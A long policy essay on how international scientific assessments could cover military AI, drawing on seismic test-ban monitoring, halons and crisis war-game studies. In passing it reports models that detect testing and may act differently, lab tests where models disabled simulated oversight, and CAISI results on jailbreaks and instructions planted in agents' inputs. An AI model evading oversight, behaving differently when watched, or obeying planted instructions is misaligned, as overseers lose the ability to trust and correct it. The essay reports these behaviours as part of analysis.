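Scientists from both blocs tried again in 1976 with a less ambitious effort that lasted much longer. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that two young researchers at a Swedish defence institute, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, had decided that occasional meetings of experts would never produce anything. The disarmament conference in Geneva accepted the idea of a permanent body and set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Members from the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain attended its early sessions, and China had joined by the mid-1980s.

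Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, notes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that the group worked only on seismic methods, for political reasons. It designed a worldwide network of stations that would send their readings to international data centres, then tested the network in three large trials.

| Trial | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
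|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| 1991 | 34 | 60 | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| From 1995 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | Washington area |

In the first trial, stations mostly sent short summaries of each tremor, including when it arrived and how strong it was. In the second trial, they also sent the recordings, which let analysts elsewhere check the summaries. A satellite link between Moscow and Washington went into service during the first days of that trial.

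The group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that the communications had worked very well, but analysts could match fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. The four data centres examined the same readings, yet only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four. Half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America thinly.

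The third trial used one data centre instead of four. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) reports that after a year the network performed about as well as theory predicted in regions with enough stations, though its estimates of tremor locations still needed work. Finding participants had taken much longer than expected, and often depended on one country paying for or training another. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary and Dahlman its chairman, so both had reason to think well of it, but each also reports weaknesses.

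After 15 years, the group had still not examined how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, although it acknowledged that this was crucial for governments monitoring a test ban. Governments were willing to pool their recordings, but judging a particular tremor to be a bomb test would have meant accusing a member of the group. That may be why the scientists put off the question for so long, though they gave no reason in their report.

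States concluded a comprehensive test-ban treaty in 1996, and its seismic network follows the outline the group drew up in 1978. The treaty has still not taken legal effect. The commission in Vienna that is building the monitoring system says its task is to have the system ready when the treaty takes effect (CTBTO, 2026).

Dahlman concludes that scientists can do useful preparatory work before governments are willing to negotiate, because governments could join the technical work without committing to a treaty. The official mandate also gave governments a reason to pay for stations and experiments. Rivals stayed in a scientific body that worked on a military subject for two decades, but they had kept its methods narrow, and it shared measurements without judging anyone.

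### Halons, military emissions and nuclear war

Halons are gases that put out fires quickly without soaking electronics. Armed forces installed them in aircraft, ships and tanks, where a fire can kill a crew in seconds. Halons also destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union joined, governments agreed to stop making halons and commissioned regular assessments of the alternatives, including those for military equipment.

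An assessor needs to know that tanks carry halon and whether another gas would work as well, and neither fact would be much help to an enemy trying to destroy a tank. Armed forces also had a reason to take part, because a force that had not explained its needs risked losing a supply its crews depended on once factories stopped production. Developed countries ended production by 1994, but existing users could still draw on old and recycled stocks, so the military did not have to give up its extinguishers immediately.

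Climate reporting gave armed forces much less reason to be open. In 1997 governments decided to report emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter separately from national totals, which also exclude fuel for international flights and shipping. Countries are supposed to include other military fuel in their totals, but they often report it within a broader category, so readers cannot tell how much of that category is military. For many years developing countries, including China, also did not have to report as often or in as much detail as rich ones.

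Outsiders can try to estimate an army's unreported emissions from its size. Suppose, for illustration, that two armies publish full figures, and that one emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for each person it employs and the other emits 30. A third army publishes only that it employs a million people. Its emissions might be anywhere from 10 to 30 million tonnes a year, and they could be higher if it flies much more than the other two. Any estimate that applies figures from a few open armies to secretive ones has the same weakness.

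Climate scientists can check total world emissions of carbon dioxide against measurements of the atmosphere, because the gas mixes through the air whoever emits it, but they cannot work out the military's share from those measurements.

The newest case is the UN's scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the General Assembly created in 2024 over the opposition of some nuclear-armed states. The panel studies the effects on people, the climate and food supplies. Scientists can model smoke, crop losses and radiation without seeing a warhead design or a target list, so fear of exposing secrets is not an obvious reason to object. A government that relies on nuclear weapons may dislike the conclusions readers would draw from the panel's report, or think the UN has no business writing one. If so, leaving out secrets would not be enough to win over every rival government, much as excluding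 military uses did not win American support for the members of the UN's AI panel.

The Assembly went ahead anyway. A panel needs willing scientists and a majority of states, but it does not need every nuclear power.

### Effects are easier to study than capabilities

The scientists who studied fallout and nuclear war examined what the weapons did to people, so they did not need governments to reveal the weapons' designs. An equivalent assessment of military AI would study civilian deaths, attacks on friendly troops, or crises that software made worse, without asking any army to disclose its code.

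The cause of harm is much harder to establish for AI than for nuclear fallout. Nuclear fission produces radioactive substances that are almost absent in nature, and a laboratory can find them in milk or bone. An investigator cannot tell from a crater in the wrong street whether software chose the target, an officer ignored the software, or the map was ten years old. To find out, the investigator would need records of who saw what on which screen, which the armed forces hold.

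The line between effects and capabilities is also less clear for AI. If researchers find that a language model recommends escalation in most simulated crises, they have described both a likely effect on the world and a property of the system. An army that uses the same model might not want the finding published, though its rivals could have run the experiment themselves.

The Geneva scientists worked around secrecy differently, by assessing the instruments that detect bomb tests rather than the bombs themselves. Researchers could similarly study how reliably an outsider can tell whether a person or a program made a decision, and publish the error rates without accusing any country.

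### Outsiders need something to measure

The Rainier test shows the value of independent measurement in checking official claims about military events. Console relates that the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked up the explosion no more than 400 kilometres away. Scientists who knew better protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded it. Even the new figure was generous, since the Alaskan record for that day contained many other signals of similar strength.

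An army that runs a language model produces no signal like the tremors that seismologists could detect. Outsiders can see some of what it needs, such as large data centres, power lines and chip orders, but these show how much computing a country could do, not what the computing is used for. Seismologists had a milder version of this problem, because they could detect a tremor far more easily than they could identify its cause. They hoped to settle the doubtful cases with perhaps a hundred inspections a year. Military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart that nearly every large data centre would be a doubtful case.

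Civilian science sometimes makes up for weak official monitoring. Dahlman observes that universities and other institutions have built so many good seismic stations that together these can monitor a given area far better than the treaty network alone. Researchers who test publicly available AI models play a similar role, but only for militaries that use those models.

### States disclose what helps them

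In 1958 the United States released measurements because they supported its argument that secret nuclear tests would be hard to detect. It also had a reason to publish fallout data through the radiation committee while the public feared the worst. Countries that joined the seismic trials mostly shared data on earthquakes, which revealed little, and some received better equipment and staff training in return. Armed forces could benefit from explaining why they needed halons, but they had little to gain from publishing a full account of their fuel use.

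The Americans were self-interested and their measurements were selective, but the measurements still had value as evidence because other scientists could examine them. The Soviets changed several of their own conclusions after doing so.

An army might publish a test in which its AI targeting program made few mistakes and withhold a test in bad weather in which it made many. Experts could use the published result if they knew how the army chose the test images, how many trials it ran and whether it reported all of them. Without those details, the result would be no more credible than the kind of announcement Fearon describes, which a state can make whether or not it is true.

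Nearly every military may benefit from disclosure on a few subjects. If two air forces use software that mistakes the same civilian aircraft for a bomber, each would gain if both corrected the error, and neither would want the other to shoot by accident. But a military that discloses such a fault also helps its enemy design decoys that exploit it. The seismologists faced no comparable problem when they shared earthquake data.

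### What cannot be proved from these cases

Five cases are too few to show which of these three conditions matters most. If each condition can be present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, so at least three have no example. The cases also overlap, since the radiation committee and the Geneva conference reported to the same governments in the same summer, and a change in Soviet or American attitudes would have affected both.

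These cases also overrepresent assessments that went ahead. Bodies that met for decades leave archives and former chairmen who write about them, while a proposal that one ambassador blocked informally leaves almost no record. If secrecy usually stops such assessments before they begin, a list of those that did begin will make the problem look easier than it is.

None of the five is a clean test of the participation claim either. The closest is the Geneva conference, where the superpowers studied a military subject together. But they had a particular agreement in mind, and each thought it might gain from the result. The United States and China have no treaty on military AI close enough to completion to give their scientists a similar reason to meet.

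## What the reports miss about military and intelligence use

An analyst advising a defence ministry on a rival's AI would probably first ask whether the rival has stronger models than those available to the public, since a developer can hold a model back for government use. She would then ask how the rival uses its models, which might include suggesting targets, sorting intercepted messages, breaking into networks or advising commanders in a crisis. For each use, she would ask how often the model is wrong and what a person checks before anyone acts on its output.

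The table compares her questions with the two latest assessments. "Covered" means a reader could answer most of the question from the report, at least in general terms. "Partly covered" means the report addresses a related civilian or criminal matter, or only part of the question. "Absent" means the report has no section on the question and does not discuss it under the nearest related risk.

| What a rival would want to know | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
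|---|---|---|
| Strength of models held back for government use | Absent | Partly covered |
| Role of models in targeting | Absent | Absent |
| Role in intelligence analysis | Absent | Partly covered |
| What known models can do in a cyberattack | Covered | Covered |
| How governments use them in cyber operations | Partly covered | Absent |
| Role in command and crisis decisions | Absent | Absent |
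| Help in making biological or chemical weapons | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Reliability in military use | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Human checks on a model's output | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Whether operators could lose control of a model | Covered | Covered |

### Where the reports come close

Neither report discusses models reserved for governments. The closest example is a case study by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of models withheld from the public. In April 2026, developers gave new models to selected organisations, including technology and financial firms, to find flaws in widely used software before attackers did. Within weeks, one model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, the new models succeeded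 in 83.1% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 22.6% a year earlier.

A rival can learn how strong these models are only because their developers published the results. A developer that built a model solely for an intelligence agency would probably not publish such results.

The Panel's findings on surveillance come closest to covering intelligence analysis, because monitoring a population uses some of the same techniques as spying on another country.

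The Safety Report covers states' activity in cyberspace in more detail. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states have used models to analyse published software flaws, evade detection and write code for hacking tools. In November 2025 one developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues do not think the evidence shows whether AI has made attacks worse overall, because an apparent increase may also reflect better detection.

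Much of this evidence comes from AI companies that caught attackers using their services. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can avoid such monitoring by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. A capable intelligence service would presumably do that, or use a model under a government contract. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless attackers and be weak evidence of what the most skilled ones do.

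The evidence on biological weapons has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes experts more efficient. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a rival state would care most about whether AI makes them more efficient. But much of the discussion concerns beginners, and evidence about states is often classified.

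The Safety Report has a section on reliability, with examples from medicine, law and software. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Image classifiers can fail when the lighting or background changes. A program that looks for vehicles in smoke would presumably fail in similar ways, and an enemy would make this worse by trying to fool it. The Safety Report also warns that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time. The warning concerns agents that work together, but two rival headquarters that bought or downloaded the same model could make the same mistake about each other.

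Both reports give reasons to doubt that putting a person in charge solves these problems. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. The Panel adds that having a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the result. It recommends assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, depend heavily on context or require ethical judgement. Approving a strike does all three, but neither report examines how officers do it.

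### States as attackers and states as users

When the Safety Report describes states using AI, it usually presents them as attackers. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses groups associated with states under malicious use. An army that licenses a model, trains its officers and uses the model under its own country's laws is not malicious in this sense. Errors in that use could count as malfunctions, but the report's examples of malfunctions come from civilian life. The systemic risks it covers are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

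Bengio made a similar division when the UN Panel published its report. In The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, he says that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". But a war could also start if two governments each used a model to warn of attack and each reacted to the other's precautions, even if neither government was malicious and neither model had escaped control.

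A wider scheme for classifying AI risks was available before either report came out. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) distinguishes misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. An accident happens when the intended use has unintended harmful effects. Structural risks are unintended effects of AI's development and deployment on society at large.

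Boulanin and colleagues apply this scheme to civilian AI, but it would also suit military AI. If a company designs a program for targeting and an air force buys it for that use, the air force is not misusing it. If a fault in the program caused a strike on the wrong building, that would be an accident. If two general staffs shorten their decision times because each fears the other's software is faster, the danger is structural. Scientists could study all three cases without treating armed forces as criminals.

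Boulanin and colleagues also explain why diplomats pay so little attention to commercial models that armies adopt. The talks on the Global Digital Compact largely left out how states might turn civilian AI into weapons, because military use was beyond their scope. The talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on responsible military AI concentrated on systems developed in the military domain. As a result, neither set of discussions focused on commercial language models that armies adapt.

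Companies may not be monitoring military and intelligence uses either. Boulanin and colleagues drew on meetings with more than 200 experts, and the small and medium-sized companies they consulted commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Boulanin and colleagues also list the UN Panel among the bodies whose work bears on international peace and security, despite its non-military mandate.

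### Purchases, trials and operational use

A good deal of information is public about general-purpose models in armed forces and intelligence services, but not all of it shows that the models are in operational use. A contract shows that a military was willing to pay for a system, a trial shows that staff have tested it, and operational use means that they rely on it in real work. News reports often don't distinguish between the three.

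The best-documented purchases are American. On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI for prototypes in "warfighting" and office work. It committed just under $2 million of this at signing, so the headline figure reflects ambition more than what the armed forces had received. A month later it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling.

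In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military staff, civilian staff and contractors access to AI for everyday work, starting with Google's Gemini, a leading model. Using it to summarise a personnel handbook is literally operational use, but a rival would learn little from it about how the United States would fight.

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for American national-security customers. It said that agencies at the highest level of national security already used the models, which refused fewer requests involving classified material. The announcement is direct evidence that a government had versions the public could not use, but it did not include test results showing whether those versions were stronger than the public ones, or by how much.

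More became public through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either but would not let a supplier set the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

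In a public statement during the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon and other national-security agencies used Claude extensively for tasks such as intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The supplier has therefore confirmed several of the uses our analyst would ask about. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not establish what the model did, which could have ranged from choosing a route to summarising a weather report.

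Amodei had a reason to stress how useful his product was, since he was arguing to keep the customer. Even so, his statement is better evidence than a contract, because officials who knew the facts could have contradicted it.

The clearest public account of AI models being used near the point of attack concerns Israel. An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that the Israeli military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI rose sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used the services to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, then compared the results with the military's own targeting systems. Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied AI services. It said it had found no evidence that they harmed people in Gaza, but it could not see how customers used software on their own servers.

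A translation error by the civilian model in this account could lead to a mistaken strike, even though the model did not choose a target. An assessment that covered only autonomous weapons or only misuse would miss this kind of use.

China's armed forces publish less about operations, but researchers can read their procurement notices and scientific papers. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that Chinese military bodies awarded in 2023 and 2024. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), they found that the suppliers included private companies and universities as well as the large state-owned defence firms. Because the notices cover all kinds of AI, they reveal more about the military's suppliers than about its use of language models.

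Evidence on the military use of open-weight models comes mainly from journalists. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. This is evidence of a research trial, but nobody has shown that a Chinese military unit relied on ChatBIT.

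In October 2025, Reuters counted a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. A tender is a request to buy, issued before any contract. Reuters also found researchers in Xi'an who claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. The claim is about speed and doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

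The American record looks fuller than the Chinese one partly because American companies advertise, sue and talk to reporters, so it doesn't show that the United States uses these models more. In both countries, the public knows that certain agencies use certain models but knows almost nothing about how often those models were wrong.

Most of this was public before December 2025, the cut-off for evidence in the 2026 Safety Report. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came too late for that edition, but about four months before the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report. The Panel expects its next annual report to inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Panel's members will have more public evidence by then, but will still have to leave it out unless states change the mandate.

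### Experiments with models in simulated crises

Researchers can study how language models behave in a crisis without access to a command post. They can invent a crisis, assign the model the role of a national leader or adviser, and record what it chooses.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues invented eight countries and had one model play all of them over 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular conflict.

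All five models escalated to some extent, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against each other. GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled even when the game began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The base version of GPT-4 was the most violent, but it had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so an army would be unlikely to use it.

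Ten runs are too few to measure rare events well. If a model never launches a nuclear weapon in ten runs, the true launch rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without a launch would lower that limit to about 10%. A government would want a much lower limit, so the experiment cannot show that a model is safe, though it can reveal a danger.

The game also had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, addressed this by comparing language models with 214 national-security experts. The experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated such teams facing the same choices.

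The models and the experts agreed on a good deal overall but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. In those discussions, the simulated players agreed far too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

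That last result matters to a military that wants to use models to predict how enemy leaders will behave. If a model gives much the same answer whatever kind of person it is supposed to imitate, its predictions will mostly reflect the model's own tendencies.

Benjamin Jensen and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) used a simpler method that allowed a much larger test. It put questions based on 400 expert-written scenarios to seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended escalation more readily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

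A general staff that switched AI suppliers might therefore get different advice in the same crisis without anyone deciding to change policy. A rival would want to know that models differ in this way, even if it could not find out which one the staff used.

All three studies have limits that would reduce their weight in a scientific assessment. The models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may behave better or worse. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the list of options, and a different list could change the outcome. A model used in a headquarters would probably advise officers who could ignore it. More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that newer models regularly detect when they are being tested. A model that detects this in a war game may recommend risks that it would not recommend in a real crisis, or may hold back to avoid an examiner's disapproval.

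Even so, the assessments regularly discuss evidence of this quality. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, and note that this happened only under particular conditions. They could have described the crisis experiments with the same care, since those studies were public before the report's cut-off date and contain no military secrets. Secrecy may explain why the Safety Report has no error rates for American or Chinese targeting systems, but not why it lacks a section on models in crisis decisions. The UN Panel's mandate is enough to explain why the Panel leaves the subject out.

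### How much rivals can learn from civilian findings

Admittedly, a rival can fill in much of what the reports leave out, because civilian findings about a commercial model largely apply to an army that uses it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it began using advanced models. A defence ministry can see what that could mean for its own networks without a military chapter.

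Open-weight models strengthen the objection. If Chinese units use a DeepSeek model, American analysts can download the same version and test it as often as they like, for example on a garbled intercept or an ambiguous radar track. They may learn more from these tests than from anything an international panel could publish.

Public test scores are a weaker guide to a model's abilities when those abilities depend on what its owner gives it. Bengio and colleagues note that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers lack the code. An intelligence service that has stolen the source code of a rival's software would therefore be much better able to attack it than a service using the same model without the code. The model's public score is the same in both cases, and the victim may not know about the theft.

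Further training can also change a model. American analysts who downloaded Llama could study its general weaknesses, but they could not reproduce ChatBIT without the military records that the Chinese researchers added. In its governance chapter, the Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, instead of the model alone. By that standard, civilian findings can describe only part of a military system.

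Bengio and colleagues' discussion of losing control of AI leads to the same conclusion. They argue that the danger depends on where people deploy a model as well as on its abilities and tendencies, and they name three features of the deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take. Their examples include energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing. A rival would want the same three facts about a model in an air-defence network. A model that can only display a warning is much less dangerous than one that can also order a radar to switch modes or pass a target to a missile battery.

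Military doctrine, the rules and habits by which an army fights, matters at least as much. Suppose two armies use the same model to suggest targets, and 10 of every 100 suggestions are wrong. In the first army, an officer spends several minutes on each suggestion and catches eight of the errors, so two wrong targets get through. In the second, an officer has 20 seconds per suggestion and catches one, so nine get through. These numbers are invented, but they show how armies using the same model, with the same published error rate, could differ more than fourfold in the harm they do.

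The objection is strongest for cyber capability, where a model's abilities matter a great deal, and weakest for targeting and command, where much of the outcome depends on procedures and training.

A rival's intentions are even harder to learn from tests. A test can show that a model is able to plan an attack on a power grid, but not whether its owner intends to carry one out. A military chapter would not reveal those intentions if it relied on statements by defence ministries, because Fearon's argument about announcements that require no sacrifice also applies to promises of restraint.

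Better evidence comes from what a government gives up to keep its options open. The Pentagon was willing to lose a supplier whose model its staff used widely, which suggests that it cared a good deal about having no outside limits on lawful use. A rival could read this as a sign that the Pentagon planned to use AI in ways Anthropic had ruled out, though the Pentagon denied this and may have objected mainly to a company telling it what to do. It also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network the same day as Trump's order, so the Pentagon may have lost less than it seemed to.

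## Other ways for rival states to learn about each other's military AI

Governments use their own intelligence agencies to study rivals' military AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep updating joint assessments of how far competitors' and adversaries' security services have adopted AI tools. China presumably does something similar. These assessments are secret, so rivals cannot correct mistakes in them, and countries without large intelligence services get nothing from them.

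### Published tests of a rival's models

Some governments also test foreign models and publish the results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own computers, so it didn't need the company's cooperation.

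The American models did better, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's were also easier to misuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

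The last figure has a military use. If a Chinese unit used such an agent to sort captured documents, an enemy could hide instructions in one of them. But CAISI did not test any system run by a Chinese unit, and such a unit might have retrained the model or filtered its inputs. Publishing the weakness also alerted DeepSeek, which could then fix it. An intelligence agency that hoped to exploit the weakness would have kept it secret, so the American government either thought it was common knowledge or cared more about warning customers than about exploiting it.

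CAISI had customers in mind when it tested the Chinese models. The Action Plan had asked it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The figures may still be right, and other researchers can download the models and run similar tests.

China cannot learn as much from testing American models as the United States can from testing Chinese ones, because American companies do not release the weights of their best models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of both American and Chinese models, but it had only the access any customer has to the closed ones.

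The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) can also help a defence ministry estimate the minimum AI capability to expect from a rival. Drawing on outside data, it puts the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, almost any army can have, within a year, roughly what a leading company sells today. The ministry can't use this estimate to learn which models a rival government is holding back or how its officers use the models they have.

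### What experts tell each other unofficially

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI in private since October 2019, in meetings that the Brookings Institution runs with a security centre at Tsinghua University. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, described the talks in the magazine *Noema* in 2020. The topics included how people should supervise AI-enabled weapons and which targets the weapons should never attack.

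Other meetings have focused on advanced civilian models. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva the year before. In March 2024 a group of scientists that included Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, agreed in Beijing on "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists made no exception for governments, so their joint position covers a subject that the UN Panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, regards as outside its mandate.

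Retired officials and professors can try out ideas that a serving diplomat would need permission to mention. They can also find out whether the two sides mean the same thing by a word such as "autonomous". They cannot share error rates or deployment plans, because the people who know this information are not free to discuss it. Listeners also may not know whether a Chinese professor's remark is a personal opinion or a message that officials approved, and the professor has reasons not to say which.

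### What officials have told each other

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither offered a way to check this, so by Fearon's reasoning each side learned little about the other's command system. The joint affirmation did show that China would take a joint position on one military use of AI.

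Talks resumed under President Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue between the two governments, though CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington had not issued a similar statement. Trump did tell reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American ones. According to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

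When Xi visited the White House in September, he and the U.S. president agreed to hold what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting was due by November. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, notes that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

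Economic officials have conducted much of the US-China dialogue on AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations days before the September summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The UN Panel is already allowed to study both topics.

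In a speech on 10 November, carried in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command of the technology. Comparing tests would help each side interpret the other's published scores, and it need not involve any model that a military uses.

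Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the American account, discussed military AI this time. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement in two ways. In one version, people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone strike on a single lorry falls under the first version but probably not the second. Under either version, an officer who glances at a screen for a few seconds before approving a target might count as taking part.

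Trump was no more precise. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least minimal limits, but when asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention armed forces. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

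It is less clear whether the Dialogue itself met. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the Dialogue, but VOA and The Straits Times describe an understanding between the two presidents and mention no separate session. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), could find neither their content nor a date for them.

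The negotiations on autonomous weapons show how much a phrase like "human involvement" leaves unsettled. After years of argument, most states in those talks accepted the wording "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Yet Bruun and colleagues report that India and Israel still questioned whether it would require control during design and deployment as well as use, and that the United States denied that existing law requires it.

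The incident channel could be more informative than the summits because it would deal with particular events. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, the US government might call the Chinese government to say it was an accident. A real attacker would say the same, so the call alone should not persuade anyone. The US government could make the claim believable by handing over the agent's logs or shutting down a system it valued. China would then learn something true about American AI, but only after something had gone wrong.

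### When institutions can keep secrets

States that will not publish what they know might still share it with somebody they trust. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this possibility in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), starting from what they call a disclosure dilemma. A government may have evidence that another country is breaking a rule, but showing the evidence would reveal how its spies or satellites obtained it. Companies face a similar choice in trade and investment disputes, where proving a case can mean revealing business secrets.

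Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can receive secrets, limit who sees them and act on them without publishing them. After failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to accept intelligence from its members. In a closed session in February 1993, its director, Hans Blix, showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of suspected North Korean waste sites. The board demanded an inspection. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended that decision before the withdrawal took effect.

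In a way, the case supports both claims about AI assessments. The IAEA learned things from protected secrets that it could not have learned from public sources, and the state they concerned then tried to leave.

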